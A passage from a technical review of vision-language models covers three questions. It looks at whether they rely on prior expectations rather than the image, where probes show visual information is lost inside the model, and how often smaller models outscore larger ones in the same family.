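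The evidence for the pragmatic effect is also easier to interpret. The correct answer to the general question is "yes" for both photographs, so a tendency to say "yes" or "no" cannot explain why accuracy changes with the photograph. For the question about a particular animal, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". A model that tends to say "yes" would therefore do worse on the exceptions even without any belief about lions. One that tends to say "no" would do better, which might explain the four models that did better on the exceptions.

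The same VLM can therefore rely too much on stored knowledge for one question and too much on the image for another. It can miss that a leg is absent when asked to count legs, and be misled by a photograph when asked about the species in general. The largest model in this experiment had about 12 billion parameters, so the balance between these errors may differ in larger models.

### Missing perception or unused perception?

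A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs may be unable to detect the third leg, or it may detect it and still give the usual answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish these cases using in-context learning, placing solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. A few examples are unlikely to give a model a visual ability it lacks, so if it answers correctly after seeing them, it probably had the ability already.

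The main set has 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual images. The tasks are counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and judging which way an object faces or where it is relative to another. Google's Gemini generated or redrew both kinds of image so that differences in style would not reveal which were counterfactual. Two people checked every image without knowing the intended answer and rejected 426 of the 936 proposed counterfactuals.

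Each prompt contained up to 32 examples from the same task. The examples covered the possible answers as evenly as possible and mixed ordinary with counterfactual images, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models.

| Model and images | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, ordinary | 86.9 | 85.4 |
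| Qwen3-VL-32B, counterfactual | 60.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, counterfactual | 67.1 | 86.1 |

The largest model tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, the two gains should have been more similar.

Further tests on leg counting with Qwen3-VL-32B support this reading. Accuracy on ordinary and altered images combined rose from 32.1 percent with no examples to 54.4 percent with 16. When Wang and colleagues replaced the example images with blank ones, accuracy fell to 28.4 percent, so the longer prompt alone did not produce the gain. Examples of counting plain shapes, with no animals, still raised accuracy to 43.5 percent.

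The examples probably also raised the model's prior probability for unusual numbers of legs, since they showed that these are common in this test. But the model still had to get the next animal's leg count from the new image, so the result remains good evidence that the model had perceptual ability it wasn't using. The evidence is weaker for the direction task, where every counterfactual object faced up or down and no ordinary one did. There, the examples may simply have shown that "up" and "down" were real possibilities.

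In other cases, the models lacked the necessary perception. The examples helped less when animals had four or five legs. They also did not reliably improve counting in images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where the models had no prior to overcome, and accuracy fell for some numbers of shapes.

Earlier attempts with fewer examples had mixed results. Vo and colleagues gave models one four-legged and one five-legged animal as examples, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5 to 25.3 percent. Adding a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 60.8 percent. However, three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, so copying the number from the unusual example would often have given the right answer.

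A model can stop giving the usual answer and still be wrong. With the same examples and hint, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the usual number only 13 percent of the time, down from 97, but it was right only 8.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the experiment's weak results to too few examples with too little variety. Mayer and colleagues also tried two examples, one typical and one rare, and the gap between typical and rare anatomy remained.

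Other evidence suggests that models can perceive details they don't use when they answer. Molmo-72B, which can point to objects by giving their coordinates, scored 48.9 percent on Vo and colleagues' altered animals overall and 90.1 percent when it pointed before answering. A simple classifier trained on another VLM's image vectors could tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones 95 percent of the time, while the full model did no better than chance. But marking objects does not always fix the problem. When Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each organ or other part, it drew the right number for 83.7 percent of typical images and 9.9 percent of rare ones.

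Telling a model to rely on the image helps only a little. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8 percent. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average.

### When a prior is worth having

Most dogs have four legs, and photographs often hide one of them. A model that relies on expectation will then correctly answer that the dog has four legs, even though only three are visible. Counterfactual tests don't measure this benefit, because they use clear images in which the usual answer is always wrong. A fix that makes a model rely less on expectation could therefore raise its score on these tests but make it worse on ordinary images.

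Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how common exceptions are. If it costs L points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains G points on exceptions, it breaks even when the share of exceptions is

r = L / (L + G)

For Qwen3-VL-32B, the 16 examples lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on ordinary images and raised it by 15.1 points on exceptions, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 9 percent of images are exceptions. The 1.5-point loss is small enough to be noise, but on counting the same model lost 7.0 points on ordinary images and gained 32.6 on counterfactual ones. For counting, then, the examples improve overall accuracy only if more than about 18 percent of images are counterfactual.

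Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If an exception occurs once in 500 cases, like a horseshoe kidney, a remedy with the same overall effects as the 16 examples would cause about 50 errors on ordinary cases for each error it prevented on an exception. It would be worth using only if missing an exception did more than 50 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary case. That could be true before an operation but is unlikely when sorting holiday photographs.

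To measure both the benefits and the harms of relying on prior expectations, an evaluation needs clear ordinary images, ordinary images with something blurred or hidden, and images of real exceptions. Results on the blurred or partly hidden images would show what those expectations contribute when the visual evidence is poor. Researchers could then weight each group by how often it occurs in use and how much harm an error does.

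Results should also separate errors that match the model's prior expectations from other errors, as *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) does for five kinds of counterfactual image. GPT-5 answered 15.1 percent of the counting questions correctly, gave the answer its prior favoured on 84.5 percent, and made some other error on 0.4 percent. On industrial images, it was correct 85.1 percent of the time. An average over the five kinds would hide how much the prior's effect depends on the subject.

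Testing only exceptions can reward the opposite habit. Mayer and colleagues turned 70 of their images into questions about treatment, such as whether to refer a patient for genetic counselling. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6 percent of the rare cases but only 22.9 percent of the typical ones. The models' written reasoning suggested that they usually picked the more cautious option whatever the image showed, which was correct only for the rare anatomy.

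## Where the information is lost inside the model

The test with five-legged mammals showed that a VLM's image vectors can contain a difference that is missing from its answers. Researchers compare internal vectors with answers in this way to try to find which part of a VLM causes a failure.

When a VLM is asked to name the breed of a dog in a photograph, its encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for a Pekinese as for a Shih Tzu, and then no later part of the model can tell the two apart from the image. Zhang and colleagues note that Tong and colleagues found that CLIP encoders often fail to distinguish certain pairs of pictures that look clearly different.

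The connector may blur a difference that the encoder captured, especially if it compresses the image. The connector in Idefics2, for example, reduces 576 image vectors to 64. If the difference stays clear, the language model may still have no link between the image vectors and the word "Pekinese", even if it can write at length about the breed. Or it may have the link and still give the more general answer "a dog".

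Some recent models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder, so this division into parts doesn't fit them. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), an encoder mainly adds information about layout, above all the ability to read text in images.

### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays unchanged. A researcher runs labelled images through the model, records the vectors at one stage, and usually averages them into a single vector z for each image. For each class c, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

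score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c)

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. It can only weight and add the numbers in z, so if it does well on new images, the classes are already well separated at that stage.

Even if a probe can detect the difference, the model may not use it. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of exactly this task, while the VLM may have seen very few. The probe may also depend on a background clue, such as the sea behind an albatross.

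Researchers can check part of this by training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels, as *Cosine Misleads* (2026) does. If that probe also does well, the success comes from the probe's capacity to learn. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes can overstate how much a VLM relies on the picture unless researchers repeat the test without it.

A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or the averaging may have destroyed it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes an exception after the language model's last layer, where only one linear step remains before the output, so information that isn't in linear form by then cannot affect the answer.

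### VLMs that classified worse than their own encoders

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that ten VLMs were much worse than CLIP at naming what a picture shows, although many of them contained a CLIP encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 22.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. The full CLIP model with the same encoder scored 74.8 percent when given a list of the class names, and GPT-4 scored 60.6 percent with the same list.

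They then tested possible explanations one at a time. Rewording the question changed LLaVA's accuracy by at most about 3 points. Cutting the list of candidate names from 100 to 2 narrowed LLaVA's accuracy gap with CLIP from 46 points to 6, but LLaVA still made about 24 times as many errors as CLIP.

Some correct answers may have been marked wrong because the model used a different name. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues computed the probability LLaVA gave to each of the 1,000 class names and took the most probable name as its answer, which raised accuracy to 35.3 percent. Correcting for names the model favoured even without the picture raised accuracy further, to 47.6 percent. The language model's prior therefore explained part of the gap, but most of the gap remained.

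Linear probes scored 77.1 percent on the language model's last layer and 85.2 percent on the encoder, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures had passed through the whole model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only the connector on ImageNet, LLaVA's own answers reached 85.7 percent. The encoder was therefore good enough, and having to write the name as text did not limit accuracy.

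The remaining explanation was the training data. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7 percent of pictures from classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0 percent from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was unrelated to those counts. This rules out the main objection to many correlations between pretraining frequency and accuracy, which is that rare classes may simply be harder to recognise.

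Captions can also supply the missing examples. Fine-tuning LLaVA on captions that named the flower brought its accuracy on flower species to 92.0 percent, compared with 97.6 percent for fine-tuning on direct questions and answers.

### Does the connector lose anything?

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, argue that the connector can be a bottleneck. For each picture, they found the k pictures with the most similar vectors before the connector and again after it, and computed

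overlap = (number of pictures in both groups) / k

In LLaVA and Idefics2, about half of a picture's neighbours changed. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90 percent did.

A test with photographs of 200 bird species shows that a change of neighbours doesn't necessarily mean information is lost. The table gives the percentage of photographs whose five most similar pictures included one of the same species.

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
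|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| Idefics2 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7 | 26.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector rearranged the image embeddings most and made images much easier to match by species. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed fixed.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. On photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, LLaVA and Idefics2 tended to answer less accurately when the part of the image containing the answer was hard to reconstruct. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may reflect the limits of the reconstructing network, so the evidence that the connector loses information is modest even for the two older models.

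### Probing one stage after another

In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table gives the percentage correct for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Guessing would score about 7 percent on the three recognition tasks and 25 percent on the other two.

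| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and species, nearly all the loss comes after the connector. A bigger language model narrowed the gap but did not close it. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, while the accuracy of a probe on the connector's output stayed near 87 percent. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this loss to the training that joins the connector to the language model. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples (0.17 percent)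 concern dog breeds.

The output probe seems to contradict the 2024 result. Both probes used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Zhang and colleagues' probe on the last layer identified flower species with 96.2 percent accuracy, while this one identified dog breeds with 25.9 percent accuracy. The two teams probably probed different vectors. Zhang and colleagues used the vectors for the picture and the question, before any answer, while Chandhok and colleagues describe theirs as belonging to output tokens. If the output tokens are the words of the answer, the probe would mostly recover the answer the model gave, which fits the close match between the last two columns. The language model may then still contain information about the breed that doesn't affect what it writes.

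Spatial questions reverse the pattern, with the lowest scores at the encoder. The encoder's vectors must still contain the arrangement of objects, although Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses it. In their own results, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.0 percent of the spatial questions correctly, while its encoder probe scored only 50.5 percent. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, and a language model with no picture scored 25.6 percent. The probe probably missed the arrangement because it used an average over all parts of the image, which removes much of the information about where things were.

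Averaging the image vectors loses less information about a property that affects the whole picture. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that VLMs are bad at judging the slant of a textured surface. Yet a linear probe on averaged vectors from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder accounted for 98.8 percent of the variation in one measure of slant. Here too the encoder had the information, and the paper attributes the failure to the point where the image vectors meet the language model.

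### Giving the probe and the model the same examples

Vompa and colleagues used Bongard problems to remove the probe's training advantage. Each problem shows six pictures that follow a rule, such as "a person is jumping on a motorcycle", six that don't, and a new picture to classify. Their probe averages the encoder's vectors for each group of six and assigns the new picture to the group whose average is more similar to its own vector. The probe uses only the 12 examples that the VLM also receives.

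The probe's accuracy is called the linear separability ceiling, though a VLM can exceed it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 93.6 percent on one set of problems, against a ceiling of 86.8 percent. The much smaller Phi-3.5-vision scored 59.0 percent against a ceiling of 84.0 percent. Its score rose to 79.4 percent when the prompt labelled the pictures and grouped them by category, so much of the shortfall came from the prompt's layout.

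Vompa and colleagues then trained a few extra vectors and placed them after the pictures in Phi's prompt. Each position in the language model can draw only on earlier positions, so these vectors could not change how the model represented the pictures. Accuracy still rose to 94.2 percent, which shows that the model had represented the pictures well enough but had used those representations badly.

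On a harder set of problems about people's actions with objects, the same method raised accuracy from 52.1 to 63.2 percent, still below the ceiling of 71.9. Accuracy passed that ceiling only when Vompa and colleagues fine-tuned the model's weights, which raised it to 78.6 percent.

Vompa and colleagues describe the gap between VLMs and their encoders as pervasive, but they count a gap whenever a model fails to beat the probe by a statistically significant margin, including when they tie. Newer software versions also considerably improved the results for one model, Gemma 3.

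### How many errors come from unused information

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimated what share of a model's errors occur even though the right information is available. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 crowded photographs. For each wrong answer, a probe checked whether the image vectors inside the language model identified both the object and its correct attribute. It found both in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

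Because a probe can report information that isn't there, they also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and ran the probe again. The share of errors with unused information is then at least

1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (share where it finds nothing after the noise)

This gives 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. Both figures assume that the probe would find nothing at least as often when the information is missing as when noise obscures it.

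Veikherman and colleagues also made the language model give more weight to the image vectors from the object's location. This intervention corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found the information and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with available information remained, so giving too little weight to the object's location is only part of the problem. The intervention also requires someone to mark the object first.

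### Correct but general answers

A model that recognises a Pekinese may still answer "a dog", and its score can depend heavily on whether that counts as correct. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) asked 13 VLMs "What type of object is in this image?" without giving them a list of names to choose from. It scored the answers on ten datasets in several ways. The strict score requires the exact label to appear in the answer. For the lenient score, a small language model judges whether the answer fits the label. The table gives both scores as percentages for two models.

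| Categories | Qwen2-VL-7B, strict | Qwen2-VL-7B, lenient | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, strict | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (objects and places) | 46.4 | 78.7 | 30.8 | 53.2 |
| Fine (flowers, dishes and pet breeds) | 34.6 | 64.0 | 6.4 | 40.4 |
| Very fine (car and aircraft models) | 0.8 | 63.0 | 0.0 | 76.7 |

LLaVA-OneVision never names a car or aircraft model correctly by the strict score, but it does better on them than on everyday objects by the lenient one. Of the 13 vision-language models, its answers for cars and aircraft were the furthest in meaning from the labels, which suggests that it mostly gave general answers such as "airplane". The judge accepted answers as general as "food" for a Caesar salad.

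The strict score, by contrast, is too low. It counts "sofa" as wrong when the label is "couch", and the car labels include the make, model and year, which few people would give when asked what type of object they see. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of scoring for LLaVA's 22.8 percent on ImageNet, so that figure understates what the model recognised.

Telling the models to be specific made their answers worse. Naming the subject, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5 percent of the general answers into specific ones. Some models therefore had the specific name available but needed a clearer question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, although it often does little for questions about images. In other cases the model named the wrong thing, and 30 to 60 percent of the wrong answers matched something else in the picture.

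### Swapping the parts

Multiple-choice questions prevent general answers, because every option is specific. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) used them to test 15 VLMs on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. Each question offered the correct name and the four wrong names that a separate CLIP model found most similar to the picture. Molmo-7B-D scored 68.4 percent, while the CLIP model that supplied its encoder scored 86.7. The best VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored only 4.6 points below the model that supplied its encoder. In the best case, the gap that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 had narrowed but not disappeared.

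Ghosh and colleagues then built VLMs that differed in one part or training stage at a time. The table starts with a LLaVA-style model that went straight to instruction tuning, and each of the next four rows adds one change to the model in the row above. The general score is the average across three broad benchmarks.

| Model | Fine-grained score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
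| Connector first trained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Newer language model (Qwen2 for Vicuna) | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Stronger encoder (DFN-CLIP for CLIP) | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, for comparison | 87.9 | 62.4 |

The newer language model improved both scores. The stronger encoder and the extra caption training mainly helped with fine-grained names. Averaged over several combinations, switching to the stronger encoder added 4.5 points when the connector had first been trained on captions and 2.8 when it had not, so a better encoder helps more once the model has learned to use it. Detailed captions written by people helped no more than captions from the web, at least with fewer than a million images.

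These experiments do not explain the remaining 12-point gap between the 73.4 percent in the table and the 85.5 percent that Qwen2-VL scored when Ghosh and colleagues gave it the same instruction tuning. They attribute the gap mainly to Qwen2-VL's earlier training on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with at most about 400 million in their own experiments, but they lacked the resources to test this.

CLIP's vectors already separate breeds and species, but a probe needs many labelled pictures to learn that separation. The gain from a stronger encoder may come from separating the classes more clearly, which could let a language model learn the names from fewer examples. The replacement encoder was also larger and took sharper images, so the swap doesn't show which of its qualities mattered.

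Zhang and colleagues repaired classification by training the connector alone. This worked less reliably in Vompa and colleagues' experiment, where Phi reached 90.2 percent with the prompt layout used in training but 73.8 percent with another. The tasks differ enough to explain this. To name a flower, a model needs a link from its image vectors to a word, which a connector can supply. Solving a Bongard problem requires comparing 13 pictures, and the language model does that comparison.

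### Which remedy fits which fault

If an encoder gives two things nearly identical vectors, training on more questions and answers about them won't help while the encoder stays fixed. Developers would have to replace the encoder, train it further or give it sharper images. If a difference is clear before the connector and gone after it, a connector that compresses less is the better remedy. The spatial results show that a failed probe on averaged vectors is not enough to justify either change.

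For breeds and species, the difference is still present after the connector, and the evidence favours training on more image-text pairs that include the names, and training the language model on them too. A model that succeeds with one prompt layout and fails with another may need only a better prompt or light fine-tuning.

However, narrow training can make a model worse at related tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions that require recognising an object and knowing something about it, such as where an animal lives. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered its accuracy from 38.0 to 30.6 percent, while fine-tuning on a mix of ImageNet and LLaVA's original instruction data raised it to 49.8 percent.

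Outside researchers can make these diagnoses only for models whose internal vectors they can read. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can transcribe a grid, trained probes on the encoders of open models but could judge GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 only by their answers. Most of the evidence about where information is lost therefore comes from open models that are smaller and older than the best current ones.

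## Differences within one model family

Larger members of a model family usually do better overall. Saxena and colleagues tested four families on nine sets of questions, and in 34 of the 36 combinations the largest member had the best score or tied for it. On the main test set of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, Qwen3-VL scored 41.6 percent with 2 billion parameters and 64.2 percent with 235 billion. In some categories, though, a smaller model beats a larger one, which researchers call inverse scaling.

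### What a family holds constant

Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences between developers. The models usually share much of their training data, so a shortage of training examples is a poor explanation for a gap between their scores, as with the Qwen3-VL variants on ClockBench.

Models in the same family can differ in more than size. The vision encoder can vary much more than it does in Qwen3-VL. InternVL3.5's 38B and 241B models use a 5.5-billion-parameter encoder, while its smaller models use a 300-million-parameter encoder. Developers may also tune each size differently at the end of training. Gemma 3 gives the cleanest comparison between sizes because all three share the same vision encoder weights.

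### Counting flips

Saxena and colleagues compared 19 models ranging from 1 to 241 billion parameters: eight from InternVL3.5, six from Qwen3-VL, three from Gemma 3 and two from Molmo 2. Each model answered the same 29,386 questions without reasoning first. The questions came from eight benchmarks, one of them split into two test sets.

For each pair of models in a family, the researchers counted the questions on which exactly one of the two was right:

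FlipInv = questions that only the smaller model got right

FlipNorm = questions that only the larger model got right

Net = FlipInv − FlipNorm

Dividing Net by the number of questions gives the difference in accuracy. The BLINK task Jigsaw had the largest Net. Sachdeva and colleagues used the BLINK benchmark to study transfer between skills. In Jigsaw, the model sees a picture with a missing corner and chooses which of two pieces fits. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B did on the 150 Jigsaw questions.

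| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **4B right** | 81 | 45 |
| **4B wrong** | 9 | 15 |

The net difference is 45 − 9 = 36 out of 150, or 24 percentage points, which is the gap between the 4B model's 84 percent and the larger model's 60 percent.

Flip counts also show how easily chance could produce a gap. If the two models were equally good, each of the 54 questions that separate them would be like a coin toss, and the smaller model would win 45 or more of them less than one time in a million. A Net of 5 can be much weaker evidence. InternVL3.5's 1B model beat the 2B model by 5 to 0 on analog electronics, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-2B had the same Net against the 4B model on graph theory, winning 15 to 10, but chance would produce a lead at least that large about 21 percent of the time.

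### 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons

Saxena and colleagues call a benchmark's categories subtasks. They report inverse scaling when a subtask has at least 20 questions and the smaller model's Net is at least 5. The four families contain 47 pairs of models, and 222 subtasks had at least 20 questions, which makes 10,434 comparisons. Of these, 375 (3.6 percent) showed inverse scaling. In 5,000 (47.9 percent), the larger model led by at least 5.

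The researchers picked the 375 cases because the smaller model was ahead, so some of the leads are bound to be luck. For each case, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a lead at least that large if the two models were equally good. It was below 0.05 in 133 cases. That count should be judged against all 10,434 comparisons, because a p-value below 0.05 requires a Net of at least 5, which none of the comparisons outside the 375 had. If all the models were equally good at everything, up to 5 percent of the comparisons, or about 520, would fall below 0.05 by chance. The actual number is lower because the larger model is usually better.

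The paper's appendix uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the number of tests, with the aim of limiting false findings to 5 percent of accepted results. The table shows how many cases remain after this correction.

| Net | Cases | p below 0.05, uncorrected | Corrected for 375 tests | Corrected for 10,434 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 183 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 76 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
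| 11 to 15 | 68 | 49 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 to 20 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| 21 or more | 16 | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| **Total** | **375** | **133** | **54** | **16** |

The last column is the fairest test because it corrects for the researchers having searched all 10,434 comparisons to find their cases. After the same correction, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. The smaller model really is better in some of the 359 cases that the correction removes, but a subtask with 30 questions can hardly produce a result strong enough to remain significant after correcting for ten thousand tests.

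Small subtasks can also mislead by producing cases that do not appear in a larger set of questions. On 29 MMMU questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's 38B model scored 62.1 percent and the 241B model scored 27.6 percent. This subtask alone produced six cases. MMMU's larger test set has 364 questions on the same subject, and no pair of InternVL3.5 models produced a case on those.

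The 375 cases also overlap, because they come from 115 subtasks. For example, Qwen3-VL's 235B model did badly on 100 questions about driving scenes and scored below all five smaller models, which counts as five cases.

Repeating the same test can change the result. Saxena and colleagues reran six of the strongest cases with the same questions on different hardware. The Net for the Jigsaw example fell from 36 to 25, while another case's rose from 29 to 37. Nearly half of the 375 cases have a Net between 5 and 7, so many of them might not show up in a second run.

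### Subtasks that recur across families

Thirteen subtasks showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families. This suggests that chance and one developer's mistakes are not the only causes, since those should affect different subtasks in different families. Five of the thirteen are in BLINK: Jigsaw, multi-view reasoning, forensic detection, object localisation and relative reflectance. The others include organic chemistry, investment, driving scenes and recognising emotions.

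Some overlap between families would occur by chance. In the published lists, 76 subtasks had a case in InternVL3.5, 54 in Qwen3-VL, 21 in Gemma 3 and 20 in Molmo 2. If these were spread at random over the 222 subtasks, about four subtasks would have cases in three or more families. The actual number is thirteen, which is evidence that something about the tasks contributes to the overlap. However, the chance estimate is probably too low because some subtasks produce cases more easily than others, especially those with many questions that the models mostly guess.

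Multi-view reasoning, the only subtask with cases in all four families, is an example. Its 133 questions ask whether a camera is moving left or right. If both models in a family guessed, the smaller one would have a Net of 5 or more nearly 30 percent of the time. Molmo 2's two models seem to have done something close to guessing. Exactly one of them was right on 131 of the 133 questions, so they gave opposite answers almost every time, as they would if one nearly always chose left and the other right. The 4B model was right on 73 of those 131 questions and the other model on 58, a gap that chance could easily produce.

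On the same subtask, the 2B and 8B Qwen3-VL models both scored 51.9 percent in the rerun, while the 32B model scored 24.1 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so an inability to see the movement doesn't explain the 32B model's score. A preference for one letter doesn't explain it either, because the score stayed below 30 percent when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The 32B model may detect the movement but report the opposite direction, for instance by giving the direction in which objects shift across the frame. In that case, the smaller models would score higher without being able to detect the movement.

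A similar problem appears in forensic detection, in which a model picks the one real photograph out of four. InternVL3.5's 2B model scored 23.5 percent in the rerun, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3 percent.

Jigsaw is better evidence of a lost skill, because the smaller models do well on it. Molmo 2's 4B and 8B models use the same type of vision encoder, but the 4B model scored about 80 percent and the 8B model between 54 and 59. The gap remained when the researchers reversed the options. Qwen3-VL's 4B model also beat the 32B model in the rerun, with a Net of 30, but this fell to 9 when the options were reversed, which could be due to chance.

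### Models that use part of their parameters

Which of two models in a family is larger can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of these groups for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total but about 3 billion active ones. It has more than seven times as many total parameters as the 4B model that beat it at Jigsaw, but fewer active ones, so the result is inverse scaling only if size means total parameters.

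Saxena and colleagues order models by total parameters, but they repeated the count with other rules. The table shows what remains.

| Pairs included | Comparisons | Cases | Share | Subtasks in three or more families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,434 | 375 | 3.6% | 13 |
| Dense models only | 5,550 | 193 | 3.5% | 8 |
| Larger has at least twice the total parameters | 9,768 | 326 | 3.3% | 11 |
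| Larger has at least twice the active parameters | 8,214 | 239 | 2.9% | 11 |

Mixture-of-experts models therefore account for some of the most striking examples but not for the whole pattern. Of the comparisons that the last rule removes, 6.1 percent were cases, about twice the rate among the rest. Neither total nor active parameters are always the right measure of size, because total parameters better indicate how much a model can store, and active parameters how much computation it uses on each token.

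### Why most curves rise and fall

Accuracy rarely falls steadily as models grow, though the term "inverse scaling" suggests that it does. Saxena and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size for each combination of family and subtask with at least one case of inverse scaling, and 87 percent of the curves changed direction at least once.

Noise alone would produce many of these turns. A curve through eight models falls steadily only if all seven steps go down, and with a few dozen questions per subtask, one step can easily go up by chance. Plotting mixture-of-experts models by total size can also add a dip mid-curve. Developers train each size separately, so one model can have a weakness that the next size up doesn't share. On Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL's 4B model scored higher than every larger model in the family, but the 235B model regained much of what was lost at 30B-A3B.

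The reversals mostly disappeared when the researchers compared only the smallest and largest members of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. The smaller model led by 5 or more in 9 of 666 comparisons, none of them in InternVL3.5. But accuracy sometimes falls steadily as models get larger. In the Qwen team's own results for CountBench, a counting test, it drops from 88.4 percent for the 2B model to 84.9 for the 4B and 80.5 for the 8B.

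### Two smaller benchmarks

Larger models also sometimes did worse on two other benchmarks from 2026, though both provide much less data. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 235 questions from students on an AI course, who looked for tasks that people find easy but leading chatbots failed. Only 43 require a text answer about an image, and most of the others are text only or require a new image. Models that answer in text had four attempts at each question.

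Two reported cases of a larger model scoring below a smaller one in the same family are weak evidence about vision. Qwen3.5's 122B model scored 10 to 14 points below the 35B model on logical, arithmetic and geometric reasoning. These categories have 17, 22 and 11 questions, most of which contain no image. A 26B Gemma 4 model scored about 8 points below the smallest Gemma 4 at ignoring irrelevant information. That category has seven questions, all text only, so the gap is about two answers out of 28.

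On the 43 image questions, the three Qwen3.5 models scored 47.1, 48.8 and 48.3 percent, from smallest to largest, with standard errors of about 7 points. The three Gemma 4 models scored 18.0, 22.7 and 40.7 percent. These results show no inverse scaling overall, but there are too few questions to rule it out in individual categories.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten visual tasks that young children can do, such as following a tangled line, reading a clock and counting body parts, with 50 multiple-choice questions per task. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 percent, while GPT-5, the best model, averaged 67.3 percent. The table gives the average scores for three open model families.

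| Family | Scores from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B, 30B) | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 (4B, 8B, 14B, 38B) | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B, 72B, 110B) | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |

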